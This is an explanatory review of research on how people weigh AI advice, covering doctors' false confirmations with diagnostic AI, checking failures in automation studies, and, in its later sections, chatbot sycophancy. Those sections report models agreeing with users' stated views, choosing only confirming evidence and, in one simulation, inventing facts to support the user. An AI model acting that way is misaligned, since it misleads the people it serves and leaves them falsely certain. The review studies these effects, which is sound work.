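Under Bayes' rule, the exponents on the advice (a) and on the person's own opinion (b) both equal 1. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when a is smaller than b, so that the advice counts for less than the opinion. In the face experiment, Kovach and colleagues estimated a at 0.51 and b at 0.78.

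The two errors partly cancel when the AI agrees and add up when it disagrees. In the earlier example, the analyst's errors overlap with the software's, so she should multiply the odds on her answer by a little under 2 when it agrees and divide them by 7 when it disagrees. If she overlooks the overlap, she will use a factor of 4 in both cases. If she also underweights the software, with a = 0.5 and b = 1, the factor shrinks to the square root of 4, or 2, which is about right for agreement but much too small for disagreement. She will seem to be protecting her opinion even though she treats both kinds of advice the same way.

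### False confirmation among doctors

These experiments either left agreement unscored or mixed it in with everything else. In the doctoral thesis *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) counted the cases where a doctor and an AI were both wrong. Eleven physicians assessed ten children for recurrent ear infections. They ranked seven risk factors, gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then saw which factors had driven it, with a chance to revise at each stage. By design, the AI was wrong about four of the children.

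The physicians started with 55 correct diagnoses out of 110 and had 58 after seeing the AI's answers. They disagreed with the AI 51 times and kept their own answer in 36 of those cases. They did so about as often when the AI was right (22 of 31) as when it was wrong (14 of 20). If they had followed the AI in every disagreement, they would have had 66 correct diagnoses.

In the other 59 cases, the AI agreed with the physicians, and none of them changed their mind. In 24 of these cases, both were wrong (false confirmations). The explanations then made physicians more inclined to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 79% when the AI was right and fell from 32% to 25% when it was wrong.

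Rosenbacke and two co-authors later reanalysed a larger experiment in which clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians diagnosed each lesion first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's advice and explanation. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) replied for the original team in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, giving a full breakdown of 1,508 diagnoses by 109 clinicians.

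| | Ear infections, AI's answer only | Melanoma, AI's answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 60% | 80% |
| Doctors correct before advice | 50% | 66% |
| Doctors correct after advice | 53% | 73% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right to disagree | 71% (22 of 31) | 45% (160 of 359) |
| Kept their answer when the AI was wrong to disagree | 70% (14 of 20) | 56% (82 of 146) |
| False confirmations as a share of final errors | 46% (24 of 52) | 32% (131 of 413) |

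Rosenbacke's thesis gives a higher figure for the ear infections, attributing over two thirds of all errors to false confirmation, but the counts do not support this. After the explanations, 33 of the 47 remaining errors (70%) were on cases the AI had wrong, and some of those came from physicians who had started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one. These errors differ from false confirmation because a second look at the disagreement could have prevented them.

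The clinicians and the AI tended to be wrong on the same cases, although Wies and colleagues describe the correctness of the two as independent because the clinicians made their first diagnosis without advice. Clinicians were wrong in 51% of the cases the AI got wrong and in 30% of those it got right, presumably because some lesions are hard for everyone. When the two agreed, they were both wrong 15% of the time.

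That figure matters for a dispute in medical ethics that Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) discussed in *The AI and XAI Second Opinion*. Kempt and Nagel had proposed using an AI for second opinions and calling in another doctor only if its conclusion differed markedly from the first doctor's. Jongsma and Sand wanted a second human opinion whether or not the AI agreed. Under Kempt and Nagel's proposal, no second doctor would review a false confirmation. Based on the melanoma figures, about one in seven of the agreed diagnoses would be wrong.

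A count of false confirmations doesn't measure confirmation bias. All 24 physicians' errors on the ear infections existed before the AI gave its opinion, and a perfect Bayesian would have kept those answers too, since the AI's agreement was a reason to keep them. The AI did harm by leaving the errors uncorrected. Evidence of bias has to come from what people did after seeing the AI's opinion. In Rosenbacke's interviews, physicians worked hard to reconcile their view with an AI that contradicted them, and sought no further information when it agreed. But the interviews covered only eleven people, who were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, so they can only suggest how common this behavior is.

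### Commitment, overconfidence and low trust

People may also keep an answer because they have already given it, which Rosenbacke calls commitment bias. One physician, who did not claim to be better than the AI, said, "I can't see a reason to change my decision". The study's design may have encouraged this, since every physician had to rank risk factors and commit to a diagnosis before seeing any advice. In the melanoma experiment, where at least two weeks separated the two diagnoses, clinicians kept their first answer in 48% of disagreements, compared with 71% for the ear infections. The gap could be due to commitment fading with time or to the melanoma AI's better accuracy. A cleaner test would have some participants revise another person's first answer, but none of these experiments did that.

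The confidence ratings in the symptom experiment are a better clue to confirmation bias than the diagnoses. Commitment to an answer can explain why people keep it, but not why they would grow more confident in it when the AI agrees.

There is firmer evidence for the role of overconfidence. Kovach and colleagues asked participants afterwards how confident they had been in their first estimates, on a scale of 0 to 100. People who rated their confidence 25 points higher gave the AI's advice about 0.07 less weight, compared with an average weight of 0.34. But confidence was a poor indicator of skill. The 32 people who never changed an estimate were right 61.1% of the time, compared with 61.8% for everyone else and 76.3% for the AI. An overconfident person can underuse the AI's advice even when she reads it correctly, because she has already overrated her own opinion.

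Low trust in the AI is also part of the reason participants revised their estimates too little. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about two thirds of the time. Someone who believes that should move from 45% to about 62% when the AI's answer is "over 21". The actual average was about 53%, so low trust doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Telling half the participants how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they revised their estimates. Low trust also cannot explain why participants responded more strongly when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed.

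Bad advice can still mislead people who have already formed their own judgement. In a pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI. When the output was wrong, their rate of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while their confidence rose by 5.7 points. Many doctors gave up their initial diagnosis, which looks much more like overreliance than confirmation bias.

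The evidence that best isolates confirmation bias comes from advice between people. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kappes and others in which participants could adjust a wager after seeing a partner's judgement. Participants took account of how strongly the partner held the opinion when the partner agreed with them, but not when the partner disagreed. Low trust or overconfidence would weaken the response to a strong opinion on either side, so neither explains why participants ignored strength only when the partner disagreed. There is some reason to expect the same pattern with AI advice. Kovach and colleagues describe an experiment by Vodrahalli and others in which lay people received identical advice labelled as coming from a human or from an AI, and they revised their beliefs in much the same way under both labels.

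### Whether expertise protects

Experts have better prior judgements, so they should give advice less weight than novices do, but it is hard to tell when they give it too little. Bashkirova and Krpan found that participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of AI advice that departed from their judgement. However, claimed expertise partly measures self-confidence, and self-confident people give advice less weight whether or not they are skilled.

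Reviews of the medical research show no single pattern in how expertise affects responses to AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. Ten studies examined whether clinicians followed the advice; five found that experts did so less often, and five found no clear relationship. The studies defined expertise differently, some by years of experience and others by level of training, which probably explains part of the conflict.

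Some striking claims about expertise rest on a weak comparison. Rosenbacke reports that his four best physicians did not improve with the AI's answers (65% correct before and after), while the other seven improved from 41% to 46%. In the melanoma data, the 15 best clinicians made 26 errors without the AI and 38 with it, while the 20 worst went from 145 errors to 99. Wies and colleagues accept the increase among the top 15 as evidence that the best clinicians lose accuracy.

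But both analyses picked out the best doctors by their scores on a handful of cases, where a high score is partly luck. If all 109 melanoma clinicians had been equally skilled, with a 66% chance of being right on each of about 14 lesions, chance alone would have given the top 15 an average of roughly 86% and the bottom 20 roughly 48%. The actual averages were 87% and 47%. The same calculation for the ear infections gives about 66% and 41%, almost exactly what Rosenbacke observed. Doctors who were lucky in the first round would tend to do worse in the second, and unlucky ones better, even if the AI had no effect on anyone. This matters most for the melanoma clinicians, who diagnosed every lesion afresh.

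Studies that define expertise by training avoid this problem, and they suggest that expertise gives some protection against wrong advice. In an experiment described in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, physicians received diagnostic advice on X-rays. Wrong advice misled all groups of physicians, whether it seemed to come from an AI or a person, but the effect was greater for internal and emergency medicine doctors, who had less expertise in the task. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports on a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI that explained its assessments of skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made lay people more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. This effect was much weaker among people with clinical training, but still present.

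A trained reader's scepticism protects her from bad AI advice but can also lead her to reject good advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* reports an experiment with radiologists and novices, and its title states the main finding. Whether scepticism helps an expert therefore depends on how her accuracy compares with the system's when the two disagree, which she can't judge from her rank or confidence.

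## How the AI's answer steers the search for evidence

Most people in the experiments so far had formed a view before they saw the AI's answer. Someone with no view may adopt the AI's answer and check it afterwards. Suppose an analyst accepts the software's label "missile launcher" and has last week's photographs of the same shed to check it against. Her check can fail in three ways. She may not look properly, leaving the photographs unopened or opening them without taking in what they show. She may look only for evidence that supports the label, such as camouflage, without asking whether a crane truck would be parked under the same net. Or she may see a crane arm and dismiss it as a shadow. A reminder to open the photographs would help if she had left them unopened, but not if she had already dismissed the crane arm.

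To tell these failures apart, researchers need to know what people looked at and what they took from it. In the experiments that recorded both, few people avoided contrary evidence altogether. Participants opened most of the information they needed, and their errors came mainly from skipping some steps and failing to take in some readings. None of these experiments varied a deadline, and several used older automation rather than AI.

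### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues work on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the translation of Lojban, an invented language.

For each question, participants first used a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and moved the slider again. After about 20 minutes of online research, without help from other AI systems, they gave a final judgement. Half the participants also received six research suggestions, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate that answer.

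Before they saw GPT-4's answer, participants were close to guessing, with average odds on the correct answer equivalent to a probability of about 54%. After the research, they were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%), so a participant who accepted all its answers would have done slightly better than average without doing the 16 hours of research.

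Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, whether the answers were right or wrong. They could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, since the factor by which they raised their odds on an answer was about twice as large when it was right. The research suggestions weakened this ability. Participants who had them gained less confidence in right answers than participants who didn't, and just as much in wrong ones.

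Experts later reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. For every question, they found at least one suggestion that would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But only 39% of the suggestions overall, and 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, were likely to do so. Many would also have taken a long time to research properly.

Everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer, so the experiment did not measure how well participants would have researched the questions without it. The participants were also lay people, and experts would know better where to look for contradicting evidence. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 used in the experiment is far weaker than current models, which would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but lay people might find the remaining mistakes even harder to detect.

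### When finding nothing counts as support

Participants' accounts help explain why doing research made them more confident in wrong answers. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Recchia and colleagues found that participants often counted a lack of evidence against the answer as support for it.

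This is sound reasoning only if the research would probably have exposed a wrong answer. Suppose the software that labels the analyst's vehicles is right 75% of the time, so the odds that a label is right are 3 to 1. If the label is right, she never finds contrary evidence. If it is wrong, she finds the contradiction 90% of the time if she is an expert and 10% of the time if she is a novice. After a search that finds nothing, the odds that the label is right rise to 3/0.1, or 30 to 1 (97%), for the expert, but only to 3/0.9, or 3.3 to 1 (77%), for the novice.

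The same example shows why the participants' growing confidence in wrong answers is a sign of error. When the label is wrong, the novice finds nothing 90% of the time and ends up 77% confident, and 10% of the time she finds the contradiction and her confidence falls to zero. Her average confidence across all wrong labels should fall from 75% to 69%. People who correctly judge how revealing their research is will sometimes gain confidence in a wrong answer, but on average they will lose it, whereas the participants gained it. The experiment had only 12 wrong answers, so some of the questions may have been unusually misleading, but the simplest explanation is that the participants overrated a weak search.

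Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, though some of the accounts read more like deference to the AI. One participant could not work out a legal question and leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was usually right. The AI's record is a good reason to accept its answer, but the participant knew that record before starting the research, so it could not justify becoming more confident afterwards.

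Another participant looked into each of GPT-4's suggestions to see whether the findings matched its answer, reasoning that a mismatch could mean the answer was wrong. But GPT-4's suggestions determined where the participant looked. This is a weak form of verification even if the evidence comes from other sources, and it may be weaker still with a chatbot that tends to agree with its user.

People can also try to check an AI by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and others in which people who could talk to a language model did better on difficult questions than either the people or the model alone. On a test of factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the questioning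 may have done no harm, but there is little sign that it helped.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can raise scores even if nobody checks the model's answers. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 47.5%. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions she knows and on the others. If she answers what she knows and copies the model on everything else, she scores 72%. A team outperforming both its members is therefore not evidence that the person can catch the AI's mistakes. In Recchia and colleagues' own trial with 192 people and the older GPT-3.5, participants who could question the model freely scored 69%, compared with 75% for the model alone.

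### What people open and what they take in

Researchers have to guess what a person absorbed from a web search, but Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulation that recorded each step people took to check a diagnosis. They trained engineering students to run a space capsule's life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid named the cause, and the students could accept this diagnosis or check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers told the students that the aid was reliable but imperfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

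In the first experiment, 42 students each used one of three versions of the aid. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students accepted. Thirteen of 14 students who worked without the aid identified the same fault correctly.

Only seven of those 18 students had skipped a necessary reading, and the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect the mistake. Students who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent about the same time as before.

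A second experiment, with 88 students, tested whether those who missed the mistake had taken in the readings they saw. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the researchers then asked the student what the readings had been.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used the aid | 42 | 88 |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
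| Had skipped a necessary reading | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened every necessary reading | 11 | 5 |
| Could not report the readings correctly | Not tested | 4 of the 5 |
| Could report the contradiction | Not tested | 1 of the 5 |

Only one student recognised the contradiction and still accepted the diagnosis, and he gave no clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected it, 73 could recall every necessary reading they had checked. The counts are small, but they suggest that a log of opened files would be poor evidence that an analyst had checked anything.

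The mix of failures varies between experiments. In two earlier experiments with this kind of simulation, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues attribute most of those errors to incomplete checks. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, puts the share of people who erred despite opening everything at up to half in the group's earlier work.

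Over a series of correct diagnoses, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which saved time without reducing accuracy. They were more consistent with the essential checks, completing 97.6% of the steps for faults that needed only two readings and 91.1% for faults that also required them to intervene in the system. Students whose aid could carry out the whole repair were the most likely to skip these interventions. People are therefore most likely to skip a check when it takes more work, although difficult cases may be where checking matters most.

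Seeing the aid fail also affected how people checked it. In the second experiment, half of the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Two of these 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. But people may learn to distrust only the function they saw fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience faults that the aid failed to announce. These participants later relied less on the aid's alarms, but they checked its diagnoses no more carefully than the others.

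### Remembering what should have been there

Manzey and colleagues think confirmation bias is unlikely to explain the errors of students who opened every reading. The students were well trained, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. The researchers believe these students kept up the routine of checking but stopped paying attention to it.

Confirmation bias may explain more of their second experiment than this suggests. Three of the four students who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level. It had been much lower, but the aid's wrong diagnosis implied a standard level. If the students had simply not been paying attention, they might have said that they didn't know. They may have misread the number, seeing contrary evidence as support, as Rabin and Schrag's model describes. Or they may have remembered nothing and, when the researchers asked,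 worked out what the number should have been.

Professional pilots make similar mistakes. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpit displays in flight scenarios where the automation could lead them into errors. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been present.

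This makes people's own accounts of how they checked unreliable. An analyst who has accepted the label "missile launcher" might sincerely cite a camouflage net that appears in none of the photographs. A reviewer reading her account would conclude that she had found independent support, when she had inferred the net from the label. The same caution applies to the written explanations from Recchia and colleagues' participants, which are better evidence of how people justified their confidence than of what they read.

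Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable for their decisions, but this had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

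### Seeing a contradiction and dismissing it

One student in 11 is weak evidence about how often people dismiss what they have seen. Skitka tested this more directly by making sure participants knew about the contradiction. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine airliner. A computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose between the two engines 18 times, each time with different figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

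Skitka scored a choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. She had balanced the reliabilities of the two sources, so a general preference for the computer would have produced a positive average. The average was 0.01, and students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. In a similar scenario about an overheating car, 69 other students averaged −0.01. Students showed no general tendency to discount other sources once they had the information from them, so Skitka concluded that people follow wrong automated advice mainly because they fail to check other sources.

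Students differed in ways that the averages don't show. In the airliner scenario, the most common scores were about 0.33 and −0.33, which means that some students sided with the computer, and others with the gauges, in 12 of the 18 choices.

The scenarios also made the contradiction hard to dismiss. Skitka told the students exactly what the gauges showed and how far to trust them, and the readings in the life-support simulation were just as clear. An analyst looking at a blurred photograph has to decide for herself whether a dark line is a crane arm, so she may be more likely to dismiss contradictory evidence than someone reading a gauge, though these experiments did not test that.

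Skitka's scenarios and the simulation could show little about people who look only for supporting evidence. Skitka supplied the evidence herself, and each necessary reading in the simulation could either support or contradict the diagnosis, so the students could not choose a one-sided source. One-sided searching is easier on the web, where people choose what to search for and when to stop, but it is also harder to measure there. The best evidence of it here comes indirectly from Recchia and colleagues' participants.

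### Searching a ranked list

Software can also steer a search without giving an answer, by ranking the candidates. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares it with a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints. A human examiner then decides whether any of them match. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether the ranking affects these decisions. They inserted altered lists into the normal work of 23 examiners, who did not know they were in a study.

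Each examiner received 160 crime-scene prints, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates, and had to give a verdict on every candidate. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons in total. Most lists contained no match, as in real casework. In the others, the researchers put the true match at or near the top or bottom.

The examiners missed 27.4% of the true matches. Overall, the ranking made no clear difference, since they missed 26.2% of matches at the very top of the list and 26.3% at the very bottom. But they spent longest on the top candidate. They were also more likely to miss a match when they compared the prints quickly, and in quick comparisons they missed matches lower on the list more often than matches at the top. The examiners set their own pace, so this is not evidence about deadlines, but it suggests that a hurried examiner might miss more of the matches lower on the list.

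The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly in the top two places of the list. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had marked more than one match on the same list, which may have been a clicking mistake. The other 12 were still concentrated near the top.

Dror and Wertheim see the effect of ranking in the lists where an examiner chose a wrong print ranked above the true match. However, the system tends to rank the most similar wrong prints highest, so examiners might have confused these prints with the true match even in an unranked list. Two further experiments gave conflicting results. In one, examiners missed more matches when the researchers shuffled the list. In the other, neither shuffling nor the position of the true match had an overall effect on how many matches they missed.

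An examiner has good reason to spend longer on the top candidate, because in ordinary casework it is the most likely match. But she risks looking at the others too briefly for them to change her mind. She would still have recorded a verdict for every candidate, just as the students in the simulation had opened every reading.

### When disagreeing takes more work

People may also check less carefully if finding a mistake creates extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that the researchers had chosen but said an AI had taken from the table. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and half also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

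The extra work of entering a corrected figure made participants less willing to disagree with the AI. They made fewer corrections, accepting more of the wrong figures but also rejecting fewer of the right ones, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Participants were right 68% of the time when they had to supply corrections and 66% when they did not, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

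About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more negative attitudes caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of its correct figures. Their advantage in accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Beck and colleagues scored seven of the ten tables, and the AI was wrong on four of those seven, a far higher error rate than most organisations would accept.

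Suppose a sceptical checker catches 75% of wrong figures but also rejects 25% of right ones, while a trusting checker catches 65% and rejects 20%. If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic is right 75% of the time and the trusting checker 71%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic is still right 75% of the time, but the trusting checker is right 79% of the time. An organisation might still prefer the sceptic if missed errors do far more harm than false alarms.

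Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how participants treated the rest. This seems to conflict with the life-support simulation, where a single early failure made students more careful. One likely reason is that the students could see the aid had failed, because a wrong repair left the warning light red. Someone who overlooks a wrong figure in a table has no reason to trust the AI less.

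Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on tables with a right one. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the reporting rules, even though the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen.

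## Chatbots that lean towards the user's own view

The image software in the earlier examples labels a photograph before the analyst asks anything, so her suspicions don't affect the label. With a chatbot, she words the question herself, and her wording can reveal the answer she expects. Her prior judgement can then influence the advice as well as her reaction to it.

Suppose a user suspects that a vehicle is a missile launcher and asks a chatbot which features suggest a launcher. The chatbot lists three. She treats the list as independent support for her suspicion, then asks why a launcher would be at this depot. That question assumes the vehicle is a launcher, which makes the chatbot even more likely to write as if it were one.

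The loop depends on sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with its user even when agreement is unwarranted. A sycophantic chatbot tends to make the same errors as its user, so its agreement is weaker evidence that she is right. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have measured sycophancy in very different ways, from agreement with false claims to support for users' political views. This makes percentages from different experiments hard to compare.

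### From hypothesis to question

People tend to word their searches to fit what they believe, mostly without meaning to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and to write a search term for it. The terms leaned towards risks or benefits in line with people's prior beliefs (correlation 0.34), but only 8% said they had searched to confirm what they believed. On six topics the researchers chose, such as nuclear energy and crime rates, the correlations were weaker, between 0.13 and 0.24, and most search terms leaned neither way.

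The wording of a query affects what people believe after reading the answer. In another of their experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries. On three of the four topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by about half a standard deviation in the direction of the query, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

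People may express their own opinions more in a chat window than in a search box. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 people research a controversial topic, such as student debt relief, and write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on the same documents. With the search engine, the share of queries that favoured a person's existing attitude exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points. With the chatbot, the difference was 15 to 16 points.

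Some of that gap may come from how people worded their queries. Chat messages were longer and more opinionated than keyword searches, and a search for "student loan forgiveness" doesn't reveal which side the searcher is on. The chatbot users' attitudes shifted no more than the others' did, and their essays were no more one-sided, but they more strongly preferred an article that agreed with them over one that disagreed.

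A sycophantic chatbot's answer to a positive test depends partly on which hypothesis the user names, so the test loses much of the value that Klayman and Ha saw in it.

### How far current models lean

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models, including recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on 20 personal decisions where either option was defensible, such as what to name a cat. Models were 24 percentage points more likely to agree when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" than when the user only asked whether Luna was the better choice. The increase appeared in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh tested both options for every decision, so a model's preference for one option does not explain the increase.

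Other wordings had less obvious effects. When the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", older models tended to agree more than with the neutral question, while newer ones in five of six model families agreed less. But nearly all models, old and new, agreed more when "maybe?" replaced "right?", by 27 points on average. A model can therefore agree less with one leading question and more with another that expresses the same preference. Parikh allowed only yes-or-no answers to questions of preference, so the results do not show how often these models would endorse a factual mistake.

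A user can reveal a view without stating it. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that six models leaned towards whatever a prompt presupposed, and that an explicit instruction against sycophancy could make this worse. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which models agreed more with beliefs expressed in the first person than in the third.

### Counting the reply as independent support

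Suppose a chatbot would be right 80% of the time on its own, with errors independent of the analyst's, but echoes her view in half of its replies. It then agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% of the time when she is wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Its agreement should therefore multiply the odds on her answer by 1.5 (0.9/0.6), instead of by 4 as it would without the echoing. If she starts out 70% sure, she should end up 78% sure, but she will end up 90% sure if she does not know about the echoing. Disagreement should still divide her odds by 4, because the chatbot never disagrees when it is echoing her.

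Many users do not notice when a chatbot echoes their views. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that novices who solved problems with a chatbot were largely unaware of how sycophancy affected its replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7% of participants' written reflections on a sycophantic AI described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% for a less agreeable one. *Improving Quality or Catering to Users?* (Li, Wang and Sun, 2025) found that answers in line with users' expectations raised trust when the information was of low quality and lowered it when the quality was high.

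Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, measured the harm a chatbot can do by leaning towards the user's view. They gave 557 people a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which participants try to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, stated the rule they had in mind and rated their confidence in it. A GPT-5.1 chatbot supplied the triples after the first, and the researchers varied its instructions.

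| How the chatbot chose triples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even triples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without instructions had about the same effect as one that the researchers had told to confirm people's guesses. Even the confirming chatbot supplied only triples that obeyed the true rule, so it misled people purely by which triples it selected. Unlike Wason's students, the participants could not propose their own triples, so they depended on the chatbot more than most users do.

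Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically why such examples teach nothing. A user has several hypotheses in mind and names one of them, with a probability that matches her belief in it. The chatbot picks an example d from those that this hypothesis would produce, and she applies Bayes' rule as if d were a fresh observation. Her belief in any hypothesis h, averaged over everything that might happen, is then

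average of P(h | d) = Σ [P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)] × P(d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over all possible examples. The P(d) inside the brackets is how likely she thought the example was, and the P(d) outside is how likely the chatbot was to supply it. The two are equal, so they cancel, and her average belief stays where it started. If half of a hundred analysts named "launcher" and half "fuel truck", they would remain evenly split while most of them grew more certain. None of them needs to have confirmation bias for this to happen. They only have to assume, wrongly, that the examples do not depend on what they told the chatbot.

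### When the next question assumes more

Sharma and colleagues found signs of the last step in a second experiment, in which they gave 148 more people chatbots that took a side. When the chatbot shared the user's view, favourable queries exceeded unfavourable ones by 43 percentage points, compared with 16 for a neutral chatbot. Users did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased towards them than the neutral one. When the chatbot took the opposite side, the gap was 12 points, close to that for the neutral chatbot, although users' essays were more balanced.

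Models may also defer to users more as a conversation goes on. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they could already answer correctly. The models changed more of their answers when a user expressed a wrong opinion over several rounds than in a single round.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100 rounds of conversation between a user and a chatbot. The user starts undecided between a true and a false hypothesis. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up.

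When the chatbot was always sycophantic and the simulated user thought it impartial, the user became at least 99% certain of the false hypothesis in half of the simulations. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. Banning the chatbot from inventing facts lowered the rate but did not solve the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which of the two true facts to report.

Simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies, reached wrong conclusions much less often. Some extra risk remained when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic, but above 50% the sycophancy was easy to detect. The remaining risk must be small because misleading evidence strong enough to make an undecided user 99% certain appears at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user considers possible. The large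 effects in the simulation come from users who reason perfectly but have mistaken beliefs about the chatbot.

Users also bring their own biases to these exchanges. In *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, a paper at the information systems conference ICIS, Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025) studied how people reason repeatedly with AI support. They measured bias in how people treated single snippets of information and in their overall beliefs. In the preliminary results, strong confirmation bias persisted in people's overall beliefs, even though the AI was better than groups of people at identifying credible information. Neither interaction with the AI nor guidance on prompting changed the bias significantly, but these results do not rule out a modest effect in either direction.

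### How sycophantic advice can still narrow disagreement

In a study of 1,510 people in the United States, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people who consulted a chatbot moved away from the side they started on. If the loop dominated, they would have moved further towards that side.

Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much money to give to a stranger, how to invest, or what a company would earn. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning. They then made some of the decisions without help and the others after chatting with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for two and a half to four minutes. The default opening message told the chatbot which way the participant was leaning. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary consumer products, and the other was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

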